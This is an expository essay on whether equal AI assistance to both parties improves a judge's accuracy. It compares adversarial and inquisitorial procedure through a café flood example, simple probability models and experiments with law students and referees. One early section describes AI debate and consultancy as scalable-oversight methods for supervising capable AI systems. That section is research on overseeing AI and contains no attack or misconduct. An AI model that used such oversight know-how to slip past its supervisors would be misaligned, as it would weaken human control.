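# Whether equal AI assistance to both sides helps a judge find the truth

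## Adversarial and inquisitorial procedure, and what equal assistance means

In an adversarial procedure, the opposing sides find and present the evidence, and a judge decides between them. Courts in the United States, England and other common-law countries mostly work this way. In an inquisitorial procedure, the judge, or people working for the judge, leads the search for evidence and the questioning. Lawyers associate this procedure with continental Europe. Legal scholars have argued for well over a century about which procedure gets closer to the truth.

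Artificial intelligence has made the question practical again. Litigants and lawyers use AI to search records and draft arguments, sometimes on both sides of the same case. AI researchers have proposed supervising very capable AI systems by having two of them argue for opposing answers before a person or a weaker model. In both settings the opponents know more than the judge, who may be a professional, a juror, a layperson in an experiment or an AI model. The question is whether giving both opponents equally good AI brings the judge nearer the truth.

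### One lawsuit under both procedures

A café floods overnight, and its owner sues the plumber who fitted a new valve under the sink that afternoon. She says he left the valve loose, and he says an old pipe next to it gave way. Suppose she is right. The evidence is the valve, a neighbor who heard water running at nine, a text the plumber sent the owner a month earlier saying her pipes were in poor shape, and a photograph on the plumber's phone, taken as he was packing up, that shows the valve without its locking nut.

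In an adversarial court, the owner's and the plumber's lawyers each look for whatever helps their own client. Each calls witnesses, often after rehearsing their testimony with them, and cross-examines the other side's witnesses, questioning them to bring out weaknesses. The judge or jury mostly listens. Damaska, in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, describes the result as two alternating one-sided accounts. In a 1991 decision quoted in Sklansky's *Anti-Inquisitorialism* (2009), the US Supreme Court similarly defined a system as adversarial if the judge leaves the investigation to the parties and decides on the facts and arguments they bring.

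Under the inquisitorial procedure, the judge reads a file on the case before the hearing. The neighbor is neither side's witness. The judge lets him tell his story in his own words and asks him questions. The lawyers can question him only afterwards, when only what Damaska calls "informational crumbs" remain.

Few real courts fit either description exactly. Sklansky notes that most European scholars call their modern criminal systems "mixed". Civil cases are even more mixed. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025), in *Reducing Disparities in Civil Procedure Systems*, point out that in Italian and German lawsuits only the parties may introduce facts, but the judge chooses which witnesses to hear and runs the questioning. A judge in Milan or Munich would run the questioning of the neighbor, but could not look for a photograph that neither party had mentioned. Hearings on Social Security benefits in the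 United States are more purely inquisitorial. In *Sims v. Apfel* (2000), four of the nine US Supreme Court justices said the presiding official's duty is to investigate the facts and develop the arguments both for and against the claim.

In inquisitorial procedure, a judge who prepares by reading the file forms an early theory and may more readily notice evidence that fits it. An adversarial judge who only listens can wait longer before forming a theory, but depends on what the parties present. Damaska guesses that inquisitorial procedure puts somewhat more information before the court, though it is possibly less reliable.

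### The missing photograph

The plumber's lawyer shows the judge the genuine text message about the old pipes but doesn't mention the photograph. This is selective disclosure, which means showing the judge only the evidence that helps one's own side, without lying. It is ordinary in an adversarial case, since neither side gains from presenting evidence that hurts it. Discovery rules limit the practice by letting each side demand documents from the other, but the owner has to know or guess what to ask for. Cross-examination can also undermine evidence that does come out. *Which is better* (Thomas, 2023) quotes the Australian judge Ray Finkelstein, who complains that lawyers routinely try to discredit opposing testimony whether or not it is true.

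Without the photograph, the judge may not know what happened. The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence does not settle the question. In a civil suit it usually lies on the person suing, so the owner loses even though she is right. Putting the burden on the plumber instead would protect her, but it would also lead to more verdicts against plumbers who did nothing wrong.

### Debate and consultancy

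The proposal to supervise AI by adversarial means is part of scalable oversight, a field that develops methods for supervising AI systems on tasks their supervisors cannot check unaided. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks one. Irving and colleagues introduced debate in 2018, hoping that an opponent would expose falsehoods the judge could not spot alone. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, possibly the wrong one, and the judge questions it. Consultancy is roughly like a hearing that only one party attends, so comparing it with debate shows what the opponent adds.

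*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical recent setup. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. The copies wrote simultaneously, so neither could answer the other within a round, and the researchers also ran each debate with the order swapped. The judge then chose a statement. The judge in such an experiment has no case file, investigators or witnesses to call, which makes debate more purely adversarial than most courts.

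### What "equal" can mean

From here on, "equal assistance" means only that both sides get the same AI tools or models. The café owner and the plumber could have equal assistance in this sense even if one of them used the tools better or started with an advantage.

The obvious difficulty with equal assistance is that the two sides may not be equally skilled at using it. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that a lawyer will get more out of a model than a person without a lawyer. The lawyer gives the model the relevant facts in legal order and leaves out the rest. The café owner, acting for herself, might type three pages about a terrible night and mention the locking nut on the second, or leave it out because she doesn't know it matters. She is also less likely to notice when the answer is wrong. In one experiment that Lou and Shin cite, laypeople and lawyers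 drafted claims from the same facts, and retired judges who did not know which drafts were which rated the lay drafts lower overall, though there were outliers in both directions. About three-quarters of the roughly twenty million civil cases that reach US state courts each year involve at least one person without a lawyer.

Lou and Shin's own test is weaker evidence. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from a law-exam benchmark and added either typos or irrelevant sentences about beautiful scenery. Three small OpenAI models generally got fewer right. Those models are well behind current ones, and typos are a poor substitute for a muddled story, so we can learn little from the result about the help a litigant would get today. The point about buried and missing facts doesn't depend on this test. Good questions from the model to the owner would close some of the gap, but Lou and Shin knew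 of no study that had measured, across several areas of law, how well models perform when laypeople describe their own cases.

If the procedure works, the side that is right has a better chance of winning, so equal assistance should not aim to give both sides an equal chance. If the owner and the plumber each won half the time, whatever had happened to the valve, the court would be no better than a coin toss at finding the truth.

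A debate between two copies of one model comes about as close as possible to equal tools and equal skill. The remaining difference is that one copy has the true answer to defend. The truth advantage is how much easier it is to argue convincingly for the true answer than for the false one before a given judge. It varies by judge. A photograph of a valve without its nut is close to decisive for a judge who has done some plumbing, but may mean nothing to one who hasn't. The advantage can also be negative when the false answer is simple and fits what the judge already believes.

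Economists have built the same idea into models of lawsuits. In *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001) model success as depending on the true degree of fault and on the effort each side puts in. Whether verdicts track fault then depends on how strongly effort affects the outcome compared with fault.

### Where AI can make a difference

In a footnote, Damaska distinguishes between searching for evidence, passing on what is found, and examining witnesses in court. The distinction is useful for AI because the same tool can help at one stage and do harm at another.

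AI can change what the parties find. Suppose the owner's assistant goes through the café's water-meter readings and discovers that the flow began twenty minutes after the plumber left. That is new information, and it favors the side that is right. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people who work in public defense in the United States. They saw the largest role for AI in this kind of work, the investigation of evidence. They saw a more limited role in legal research and in dealing with clients, and thought AI least suited to courtroom representation and defense strategy.

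Equal assistance can also change what the parties disclose, because it can help one side withhold evidence and the other side request it. The plumber's assistant may find the incriminating photograph among four thousand others, and his lawyer then knows exactly what to withhold. The owner's assistant may tell her to demand every picture the plumber took that day. Equal assistance leads to more disclosure only if the second effect is larger.

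Well-drafted arguments can make a dispute clearer for the judge, but they can also make it longer, and easier drafting brings more disputes to court. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who represent themselves in US federal civil courts, raises the possibility that litigants' capacity to draft will grow faster than the courts' capacity to process what they file. Complaints that the study flagged as AI-written were dismissed more often and ended at earlier stages, so the extra work may fall on the first round of review. A judge with less time for each case will presumably compare the two sides less accurately.

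### An illustration with two numbers

A small model helps to keep these effects apart. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

The gap is the truth advantage, meaning the average amount by which the true side's case looks stronger to this judge. The noise is the typical size (the standard deviation) of the judge's error in comparing the two cases. The judge picks whichever side looks stronger, so the decision is correct unless an error in favor of the false side is larger than the gap. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance of a correct decision is Φ(gap/noise), where Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal distribution that lies below x. With no gap, the chance is 50%.

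| What happens | Gap | Noise | Chance of a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 1 | 84% |
| Both sides' cases improve by the same amount | 1 | 1 | 84% |
| The cases get longer and the noise doubles | 1 | 2 | 69% |
| Better search doubles the gap | 2 | 1 | 98% |

The second row shows the natural first guess about equal assistance, that both sides improve and the chance stays the same. The other two rows show how perfectly equal assistance can still change it. These two effects can also cancel out. If the gap and the noise both double, the chance is back at 84%, and anyone who looked only at verdicts would conclude that AI had done nothing.

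The noise can have causes other than overwork. Thomas quotes the legal scholar Hilary Evans Cameron as saying that police officers, prosecutors, judges and laypeople assess credibility only slightly better than chance. Both procedures share this weakness, and giving the parties AI does not directly fix it.

Katz's *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure* presents an earlier economic model similar to the one above, in which a court finds for the plaintiff with probability F[(P + M − D)/S]. P and D are the numbers of arguments that the plaintiff and the defendant produce. M is the number of arguments by which the plaintiff starts ahead or behind because of the merits of the case and the burden of proof. S is the spread of the random influences on the decision, and F is their distribution function. Adding ten arguments to each side leaves the probability unchanged. The illustration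 above differs mainly in that it follows the side that is right instead of the plaintiff.

Suppose a burden of proof takes half a unit from the plaintiff's side, with the gap and the noise both at 1. A plaintiff who is right then wins 69% of the time, and a defendant who is right wins 93% of the time. If each side is right equally often, the burden lowers overall accuracy from 84% to 81%, and most of the errors are against plaintiffs.

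Noise can also make a judge more accurate. Katz finds that a more erratic court generally helps the underdog, who is sometimes telling the truth. If the false side's case consistently impresses the judge more, comparing the two cases more carefully makes the judge less accurate. With a gap of −0.5 and noise of 1, the judge is right only 31% of the time. Doubling the noise raises that to 40%, and halving it lowers it to 16%.

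The second row's assumption that equal help means equal improvement deserves the most suspicion. In Katz's model, when arguing becomes cheaper for both parties, the party that gains is the one whose returns to extra effort diminish more slowly. In his worked example, the number of arguments grows with the logarithm of spending. If the merits are even, the plaintiff's chance of winning is then X/(X + Y), where X is the plaintiff's spending and Y is the defendant's, and doubling both leaves that chance unchanged. But if each doubling buys the plaintiff twice as many arguments as it buys the defendant, the formula becomes X²/(X² + Y), and when both sides go from one unit to two, the plaintiff's chance rises from 50% to 67%.

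The algebra doesn't determine whether the side that gains in this way is right. The café owner may run out of records to find while the plumber's AI assistant keeps producing other explanations, such as frost, a bad washer or a repair by the previous tenant. Or each new record may contradict one of those explanations until the plumber has none left. Equal AI assistance may widen the gap, add to the noise or have no net effect. The question for each of the cases, from mock trials with law students to debates between AI systems, is which of these happens.

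## The 1970s experiments with law students as opposing lawyers

In the early 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began a series of experiments at the University of North Carolina comparing adversarial and inquisitorial procedure. Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, reports that they claimed adversarial procedure was better both at establishing the facts and at countering bias. Their experiment on how lawyers find and pass on evidence is the most relevant to equal assistance, because the students on both sides bought facts on the same terms.

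### Buying facts for a client or for the court

*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested a common argument for partisan lawyers, that all the relevant facts are most likely to come out if each side has an advocate looking for whatever helps it. In the experiment, 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in a criminal case. In the case, two friends, Adams and Zemp, had begun to gamble heavily together and met in a tavern to talk it over. Zemp knocked Adams to the floor and threw something at him, and Adams stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The only issue was whether Adams had gone beyond self-defense.

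The researchers wrote additional facts about the case and had eight law students rate how far each one favored Adams or Zemp. The participants then used points to buy as many facts as they liked over five rounds. Each new fact cost more than the last, much as a lawyer spends little on the papers at hand and a lot on tracing a witness who has moved away. The participants believed that the points they had left would affect their pay. After the fifth round, they chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

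Half of the students were partisans. The researchers told them to advance one party's interests and said that their pay depended partly on winning. The other half were neutral. Their job was to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay didn't depend on the verdict. The researchers also told each student whether the opposing lawyer was partisan or neutral, and arranged for 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts each student found to favor that student's side.

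The researchers used two partisan lawyers to model adversarial procedure and two neutral lawyers to model inquisitorial procedure. They likened a partisan facing a neutral lawyer to a German criminal court, where the prosecutor is less of an advocate than in an American court. They had Soviet criminal courts in mind for the pairing of two neutral lawyers.

The students sat in separate cubicles, and some did not have the opponent they had been promised. The researchers matched them into pairs afterwards, with only five to ten pairs in each condition. The experiment measured what evidence would have reached a judge, but nobody decided the case, so the results don't show what a judge would have concluded.

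### What reached the judge

Partisans bought reliably more facts than neutral students only when the facts were against them. When half or three-quarters of the facts were on their side, the two groups bought about the same number, and any differences could easily be chance. With 25% of the facts in their favor, partisans bought an average of 24.5 facts when facing a neutral opponent and 27.5 when facing another partisan. Neutral students in the same position bought 19.0 and 21.5. Partisans with 75% of the facts in their favor bought 19.5 and 17.0.

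Lind and colleagues attribute this to the students' different reasons for gathering facts. A neutral lawyer can stop once he feels sure what happened. A partisan can also stop if the facts so far favor her client, but if they favor the other side, she has to keep looking until she has enough favorable facts to make a case.

The partisans almost always passed on facts selectively. The researchers scored each student on a scale where 0 means passing on the same mixture of facts the student had found, and 1 means passing on only what helped. Partisans averaged between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the condition, and neutral students between 0.01 and 0.15.

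Partisans did pass on slightly more unfavorable evidence when the opponent was also a partisan, which the researchers hadn't expected. They suggest that facing a partisan opponent made the students more eager to win, so that they misread some damaging facts as helpful. In support, they found that students who overestimated how much of the evidence favored their side also tended to pass on more unfavorable evidence. In *Procedural Justice*, a 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's book on the experiments, Diamond and Zeisel offer another explanation, that a lawyer who expects the opponent to reveal something damaging may prefer to reveal it first, as defense lawyers often do with a client's criminal record.

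The disagreement affects what we can expect from equal AI assistance. If Diamond and Zeisel are right, giving the café owner a good AI search tool could make the plumber's lawyer more open about the photograph, because he would expect her to find out about it. If the students were only misreading their own evidence, a stronger opponent would not make lawyers more open.

Pairs of partisans did not give the judge more facts. The average number of distinct facts ranged from 18.1 to 20.3 across the conditions, with no reliable difference between them, but the proportion favoring each side changed. In the first row of the table, the first number in each split is the share of facts favoring the weaker side. In the two rows for mixed pairs with balanced or favorable evidence, it is the share favoring the partisan.

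| Evidence found | Two neutral lawyers | One partisan, one neutral | Two partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–75 | 25–75 | 33–67 (partisan on the weaker side) | 36–64 |
| 50–50 | about 50–50 | 60–40 | about 50–50 |
| 75–25 | the first row reversed | 88–12 (partisan on the stronger side) | the first row reversed |

When only one lawyer was partisan, he tilted the evidence towards his client, however balanced it was at the start. He passed on everything that helped his client, while the neutral lawyer passed on only some of what hurt that client. When both lawyers were partisan, balanced evidence stayed balanced, but a lopsided case looked closer than it was.

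Freedman (1998), a law professor, reads the results as support for his earlier claim about partisan lawyers, which the experiment was designed to test. He stresses that a partisan with unfavorable evidence searches more thoroughly, and concludes that in such cases the adversarial system is the most likely to bring all the relevant facts before the judge. The count of distinct facts does not support this conclusion. When the evidence was lopsided, two partisans gave the judge 18.1 facts on average, the lowest figure in the experiment, though the difference from the other figures may well be due to chance. The losing side's extra work changed the proportion of facts favoring each side but did not increase the total.

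### Where the pull towards balance comes from

Withholding alone would not have produced the 36–64 split. If two partisans each found 20 facts from the same 25–75 mixture and passed on only those that helped their own side, the weaker side would hand over 5 and the stronger side 15, so the judge would still see a 25–75 split.

The difference comes from the weaker side's greater effort. The weaker partisans bought 27.5 facts on average, of which a quarter, or about 6.9, helped them. The stronger ones bought 17.0, of which three-quarters, or about 12.8, helped them. If each side hands over only its helpful facts, the weaker side supplies 6.9 out of 19.7, or 35%, close to the 36% that the researchers reported.

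If a share p of the evidence favors the weaker side, and the two sides find n₁ and n₂ facts, the weaker side's share of what the judge sees is pn₁/(pn₁ + (1 − p)n₂). This share exceeds one-half when n₁/n₂ exceeds (1 − p)/p. With a 25–75 mixture, the weaker side would have to find more than three times as many facts as the stronger side to appear ahead. In the experiment it found about 1.6 times as many.

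### Correcting bad luck or hiding the better case

Lind and colleagues interpret the pull towards balance favorably. The evidence lawyers find may, by chance, be unrepresentative of all the evidence there is. Two neutral lawyers would pass this skew on to the judge, but two partisans reduce it because the side with the weaker evidence keeps looking. In a footnote, the researchers acknowledge that if the evidence found is an accurate sample, the same search keeps the judge from seeing the full strength of the better case.

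The experiment cannot show which of these readings is right, because the researchers fixed the share of favorable facts. A student who kept buying facts found the same mixture, since there was no larger body of evidence with a different balance to uncover. The students seem to have allowed for some luck in what they found. Those who found 25% of the facts in their favor guessed on average that the share in the whole case was 31%, and those who found 75% guessed 70%.

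Suppose that in the café case, 20 facts come to light early, 5 for the owner and 15 for the plumber, and that whoever has most of the evidence in the whole record is right. If 60% of the whole record favors the owner, the early facts are misleading by chance. The owner then finds 20 more facts and shows the judge only the 12 or so that help her, while the plumber stops searching. The judge now sees 17 facts for her and 15 for him, and correctly favors her. Two neutral lawyers who stopped at 20 facts would have given the judge a 25–75 split in the plumber's favor.

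Now suppose the early finds were typical, so that the plumber is right. If the owner finds 20 more facts, only about 5 of them help her, and the judge sees 10 facts for her and 15 for the plumber. The plumber is still ahead, but by less than he should be. If she finds 60 more instead of 20, she has about 20 helpful facts to his 15, and her extra search has misled the judge.

How much correction is reasonable depends on how close disputes usually are. If most disputes have nearly balanced evidence, a sensible observer should start out as if she had already seen 8 facts on each side. After seeing 5 more facts for one side and 15 for the other, her best estimate of the weaker side's true share is 13 out of 36, or 36%, the same as two partisans produced. If lopsided disputes are as common as balanced ones, she should start out as if she had seen only one fact on each side. Her estimate is then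 6 out of 22, or 27%, and the partisans' 36% corrects far too much.

Cases that reach trial may well be closer than disputes in general. Diamond and Zeisel point out that the overwhelming majority of cases between parties with competing interests settle before trial, and lopsided ones may be the easiest to settle. If so, the favorable reading is more plausible in a courtroom than it would be from the numbers alone.

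Even a justified correction from 25% to 36% leaves the same side ahead, so a judge who picks the side with more evidence would decide the same way with or without it. The correction helps a judge who must be very sure before deciding, and the researchers thought it suited a system that demands overwhelming proof. It can hurt a judge who makes mistakes in comparing the cases, because the stronger side's lead falls from 50 percentage points to 28. If the gap in the earlier two-number illustration shrinks in proportion, from 1 to 0.56, and the noise stays at 1, the chance of a correct decision drops from 84% to 71%.

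### Making search cheaper for both sides

Lind and colleagues did not vary the price of facts, so we can only infer how cheap AI search would have affected their lawyers. Much would depend on how far each side searched at the lower price.

If both sides can read everything, equal assistance helps the judge whatever the early evidence happened to show. Each fact in the experiment favored one party or the other, so if both partisans had found every fact and handed over only those that helped them, the judge would still have received the complete record. The weaker side could not have gained by searching longer, and the judge would have seen the full extent of the stronger side's lead.

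If search becomes easier but is still incomplete, the result is less reassuring, because the partisans' distortion is as large as before and most of the justification for it is gone. Suppose both sides search ten times as much as before. The weaker side still searches about 1.6 times as hard as the stronger side, so a 25–75 mixture still reaches the judge as roughly 35–65. But a sample ten times as large is much less likely to be unrepresentative by chance. The observer who expected a close dispute, and who has now seen 50 facts on one side and 150 on the other, should put the weaker side's share at 58 out of 216, or 27%.

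It would be worse if the side that was ahead stopped early while the other kept searching with its AI. In the experiment, partisans with favorable evidence bought the fewest facts, but they could not see what the opponent was doing. A plumber's lawyer who knew that the owner had the same search tool would have a good reason not to stop at 17.

Diamond and Zeisel doubt that losing lawyers search harder outside the laboratory. Each student had only one case, while a public defender has many and may put the hours into those that look winnable and seek a plea bargain in the rest. Fast search weakens this objection, since a defender who can search every file in minutes no longer has to choose among clients in the same way. It would make real cases somewhat more like the experiment, including its tendency towards balance.

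All of this assumes that both sides can search the same material, which isn't true of the photograph on the plumber's phone. Block and Parker's later experiments examined what happens when only one side knows a decisive fact.

### A judge who already expects guilt

Thibaut, Walker and Lind had already studied the judge's part in the process in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decision Making* (1972). They wanted to test the legal scholar Lon Fuller's claim that only hearing two opposing advocates effectively counters a judge's tendency to settle on a theory too early.

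The case again involved a tavern brawl and a claim of self-defense. The researchers reduced it to 50 short statements, half suggesting that the defendant had acted lawfully and half that he had not. College students served as judges. To bias half of the judges, the researchers first read them a series of cases in which similar conduct had mostly turned out to be unlawful.

In the adversarial version, two students sat at tables marked "prosecution" and "defense", and each read out the 25 statements for one side. In the nonadversarial version, one student read all 50, still grouped by side. The researchers also varied which side's statements came first.

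Among the unbiased judges, it made no reliable difference whether one person or two read the statements. The biased judges found the defendant guilty more often when one person read everything. The difference was largest partway through, when they had heard only the statements against him. The side that came last also had more influence on the judges. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount what they hear from someone they expect to be partisan, but assume a single presenter is balanced and listen less critically.

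Damaska accepted these results but denied that they had much to do with finding the truth. The judges heard statements that they were apparently meant to take as true and applied a legal standard to them, without weighing any evidence. To Damaska, that looked more like listening to closing arguments than hearing witnesses. The nonadversarial version also lacked a judge who asks the questions, which is the defining feature of that procedure. Both groups of judges only listened to facts that someone else had already sorted into two sets.

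His most damaging point was that the case had no right answer. With 25 statements on each side, nobody could say whether the defendant was guilty, so the judges who resisted their bias may have reached the wrong verdict. A procedure that produces fewer guilty verdicts will convict fewer innocent people, but it may also acquit more guilty ones, so the number of convictions alone doesn't measure accuracy.

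Damaska also thought the case was unusual because its facts were perfectly balanced, so a small influence could decide the verdict. He suspected that an instruction to convict only if guilt was beyond reasonable doubt might have eliminated the difference. In his view, the study supported the narrow claim that in a close case, two opposing summaries of the established facts counter an expectation of guilt better than one does. This claim is still useful for AI debates, where both human and AI judges may start with beliefs about the answer.

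Freedman, who defends the adversarial system, calls the criticism of the 1972 study "devastating" but maintains that the later experiments avoided the study's errors. That is only partly true of the 1973 experiment. It did let lawyers search for evidence, but its inquisitorial version had two neutral lawyers and no investigating judge, and, like the 1972 study, it had no right answer to check verdicts against. Diamond and Zeisel complain that the inquisitorial procedures in the Thibaut and Walker experiments were sometimes parodies of real European practice.

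### An experiment with a right answer

Damaska proposed a better test. Researchers would film a staged crime, such as a drunk driver killing someone, and list everything a careful viewer could observe. Other people would watch the film and serve as witnesses. Researchers could also plant a false witness among them to see how much damage he did.

Half of the judges would first see film clips that led them to expect a certain kind of event. Skilled lawyers would prepare and question the witnesses in the adversarial trials, and the judge would question them in the nonadversarial ones. Every judge would then list specific findings, such as how fast the car was going, for the researchers to check against the film.

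The plan had practical problems. American researchers would have trouble finding people trained both to question witnesses and to judge, and European researchers would have trouble finding lawyers who could cross-examine. One procedure might also produce findings on more questions than the other, so Damaska would compare accuracy only on the facts both covered. This is a sensible way to measure precision, but it would miss any advantage one procedure had in uncovering more facts.

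Researchers tested part of his plan in the laboratory. *Adversary pretrial procedures and testimonial evidence effects* reports two studies in which students watched a film of a fight, talked to a student playing a lawyer, and testified a week later. Those who had talked to a partisan lawyer tended to slant their testimony towards the lawyer's client, and that testimony influenced people who had not seen the film. But when the partisan lawyer scored low on a measure of manipulativeness, the testimony often hurt the lawyer's own client.

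In the 1973 experiment partisan lawyers could only choose among facts, but in this one they changed what the witnesses reported, which is harder for a judge to detect. But each witness spoke to only one lawyer, so the studies don't show whether the distortions from two equally skilled opponents would cancel out. If they did not, better preparation on both sides would make the judge's information worse.

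### Seeming accurate and being accurate

Much of the later research measured how fair or accurate a procedure seemed to people. In *Procedure and outcome effects on reactions to adjudicated resolution of conflicts of interest* (1980), researchers led 111 male undergraduates to believe they had been accused of something they knew they had not done. After an adversarial or nonadversarial trial, the students were told they had been found innocent or guilty. They rated the verdict as more accurate and less biased when it followed an adversarial trial. But all of them were innocent, so a guilty verdict was equally wrong under either procedure.

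*The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (Sevier, 2014) found that people thought adversarial procedure produced less truth but more justice than inquisitorial procedure. In a second study, Sevier found that litigants' views of how much truth and justice the adversarial system had delivered depended heavily on the outcome of the case, while their views of the inquisitorial system did not.

The law students' judgments of fairness in the 1973 experiment also depended on circumstances. Partisans thought a partisan opponent less fair than a neutral one only when the evidence was against their own side. If the café owner and the plumber both left an AI-assisted hearing convinced that the judge had decided correctly, their satisfaction would matter to the court, but it would not show whether the valve had been loose.

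## Experiments on who knows the decisive fact

Damaska wanted an experiment in which researchers could check a judge's findings against what had really happened. Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and two colleagues later ran a series of experiments using disputes that had a right answer, and published the results in 2000 as *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*. Two participants, called Mr. Right and Mr. Wrong, had a dispute before a third, the referee. Mr. Right deserved to win, and Mr. Wrong knew a fact that would have discredited his own case. The researchers measured whether the hidden fact came out and whether the referee decided correctly.

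In the adversarial version, the referee did nothing until it was time to decide, and the two parties controlled the search for facts and their presentation. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the whole inquiry, and the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the outcome.

The researchers also varied what Mr. Right knew about the damaging fact. Under private information, he knew nothing about it, and under correlated information, he had a clue to what it was. With private information, the inquisitorial version was better at bringing out hidden facts and reaching the right decision, but the adversarial version was better at both when information was correlated.

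In the café case, the photograph is private information if the owner doesn't know the plumber took one. The information is correlated if she saw him hold his phone under the sink, so she knows to ask for the picture even though she doesn't know what it shows.

The reversal probably comes from who can use the clue. An owner who doesn't have one doesn't know what to ask about, while a referee who controls the inquiry can question the plumber about everything he did that afternoon. An owner who has a clue can act on it directly in an adversarial hearing, but if she is only a witness, it may go unused unless the referee happens to ask her about it.

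The inquisitorial referee in these experiments had more power than many real judges. A civil judge in Italy or Germany, for example, has to stay within the facts the parties raise, so the inquisitorial advantage when information is private may be smaller there.

### What a judge can learn from silence

Judges often have to decide cases in which neither side has proved anything. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, argued that the strength of adversarial procedure lies in these cases. Emons and Fluet (2016), in *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, describe the core of his model. The decision-maker chooses between two options, and the parties want opposite outcomes. Presenting evidence costs the parties nothing, but they sometimes have none. A silent party may therefore lack evidence or be withholding evidence that would hurt it.

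Suppose, as a simplified example, that the owner and the plumber are each right half the time. Whichever is right can prove it with probability q, which may differ between the two. Nobody can forge proof, so the side that is wrong either has no evidence or withholds what it has. The judge decides correctly if proof appears, and otherwise she has to guess.

When q is 0.5 for both sides, proof appears in half of all cases and the judge guesses correctly in half of the rest, so she is right 75% of the time. When q is 0.8 for both, she is right 90% of the time.

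Suppose that plumbers usually keep records and café owners don't, so that q is 0.8 for the plumber and 0.2 for the owner. Take 200 floods, with each side right in 100 of them. The plumbers who are right prove it in 80 cases, and the owners who are right prove it in 20. The judge hears no proof in the other 100 cases, and the owner is right in 80 of them. A judge who knows that plumbers have better records will decide every case without proof for the owner. She makes 20 mistakes, all against plumbers who are right but can't prove it, and is correct 90% of the time. A judge who tosses a coin in the cases without proof makes 50 mistakes and is correct 75% of the time.

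| Owner's q | Plumber's q | Silence counts against the plumber | Coin toss after silence | Silence counts against the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 90% | 75% | 60% |

If the judge counts silence against one side, accuracy is (1 + q)/2, where q is that side's chance of proving its case when it is right. The other side's q has no effect because that side wins even without proof. If the judge instead tosses a coin when neither side offers proof, accuracy is 1/2 + (q₁ + q₂)/4, so both sides' abilities matter equally.

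Making the two sides equal does not in itself help the judge in this example. Changing the plumber's 0.8 and the owner's 0.2 to 0.5 each keeps their average ability the same but lowers the best accuracy a judge can reach from 90% to 75%. Raising the owner from 0.2 to 0.8 also makes them equal. This adds no accuracy for a judge who already reads the plumber's silence correctly, but it adds 15 percentage points for one who responds to that silence by tossing a coin.

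Shin compared the two opponents with an arbitrator who investigates alone and is, on average, as well informed as they are. In the example, an investigator who discovers the truth half the time and otherwise guesses is right 75% of the time. Two opponents with abilities of 0.8 and 0.2 have the same average, but with them the judge can be right 90% of the time. Shin's 1996 working version attributes the adversarial advantage to increasing returns, meaning that later improvements in one party's information are worth more than earlier ones. In the example, raising the owner's q has no effect until it passes the plumber's 0.8, and after that each ten points add five points of accuracy. The lone investigator has no increasing returns. In this simplified example, the adversarial advantage comes entirely from the gap between the two sides, so two equally informed opponents do no better than the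 investigator.

A judge can use the gap only if she knows which side is better informed, and AI could make that harder to tell. Suppose the owner's assistant learns to combine meter readings, alarm logs and messages, so that owners who are right can now prove it 90% of the time. The judge should then rule against silent owners, which would make her right 95% of the time. If she keeps ruling against silent plumbers, she stays at 90% and gains nothing from the owner's better evidence.

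### What the referees did when nothing came out

Real people may not reason about silence in this way. Block and Parker (2004), in *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding*, used part of the data from the earlier experiments to study disputes in which the decisive fact stayed hidden. They found that the referees did not follow the reasoning in Shin's model. Shin's theory implies that adversarial decisions should be more accurate when one party is better informed, but in these disputes the inquisitorial referees were more accurate.

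Some of the difference in accuracy may come from the disputes being compared. Each procedure brought out some hidden facts and missed others, so the disputes in which the fact stayed hidden may have differed between the two. An inquisitorial referee also questioned the parties herself, and may have picked up hints from an evasive answer even when the fact never emerged.

The adversarial referees also tended more strongly to divide the money equally, as Block and Parker had already reported in a 2000 working paper. This fits the prediction in Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) that adversarial procedure leads to moderate outcomes and inquisitorial procedure to extreme ones. A passive referee might split the money because she has heard two people fail to prove their case, and the two failures look the same unless she thinks about which of them should have been able to prove it.

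On average, an equal split gives the side that is right the same share as a coin toss would. With abilities of 0.8 and 0.2, half of the disputes end without proof, and in each of those the side that is right gets half of what it should. Over all disputes it gets 75%, compared with 90% from a judge who correctly interprets silence. The split does protect people from losing everything through bad luck, which some may value.

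Equal assistance can help judges like these more than it helps the ideal judge in Shin's model. Suppose AI raises the owner's chance of knowing the decisive fact from 0.2 to 0.8 and leaves the plumber's at 0.8. With a judge who splits after silence, the side that is right then gets 90%, up from 75%, while the ideal judge already gave that side 90% without the AI. If most real judges reason about silence as poorly as the referees did, helping the less informed side does more good than the theory alone would suggest.

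### The burden of proof as a substitute

Courts often have to give a yes or no answer, such as whether the plumber is liable, even when the evidence doesn't settle the question. Hay and Spier's *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* calls burden of proof rules "central to the adversary system". These rules can settle how to interpret a party's silence if judges don't work it out themselves.

In the example, the burden of proof determines who loses the silent cases. If the plumber bears it, the judge is right 90% of the time. If the owner bears it, the judge is right only 60% of the time, which is worse than if she decided the silent cases by tossing a coin, and every mistake is against an owner who was right. The usual civil rule puts the burden on the owner. So a burden of proof is a good substitute for inference only if the law puts it on the side that would normally have the evidence.

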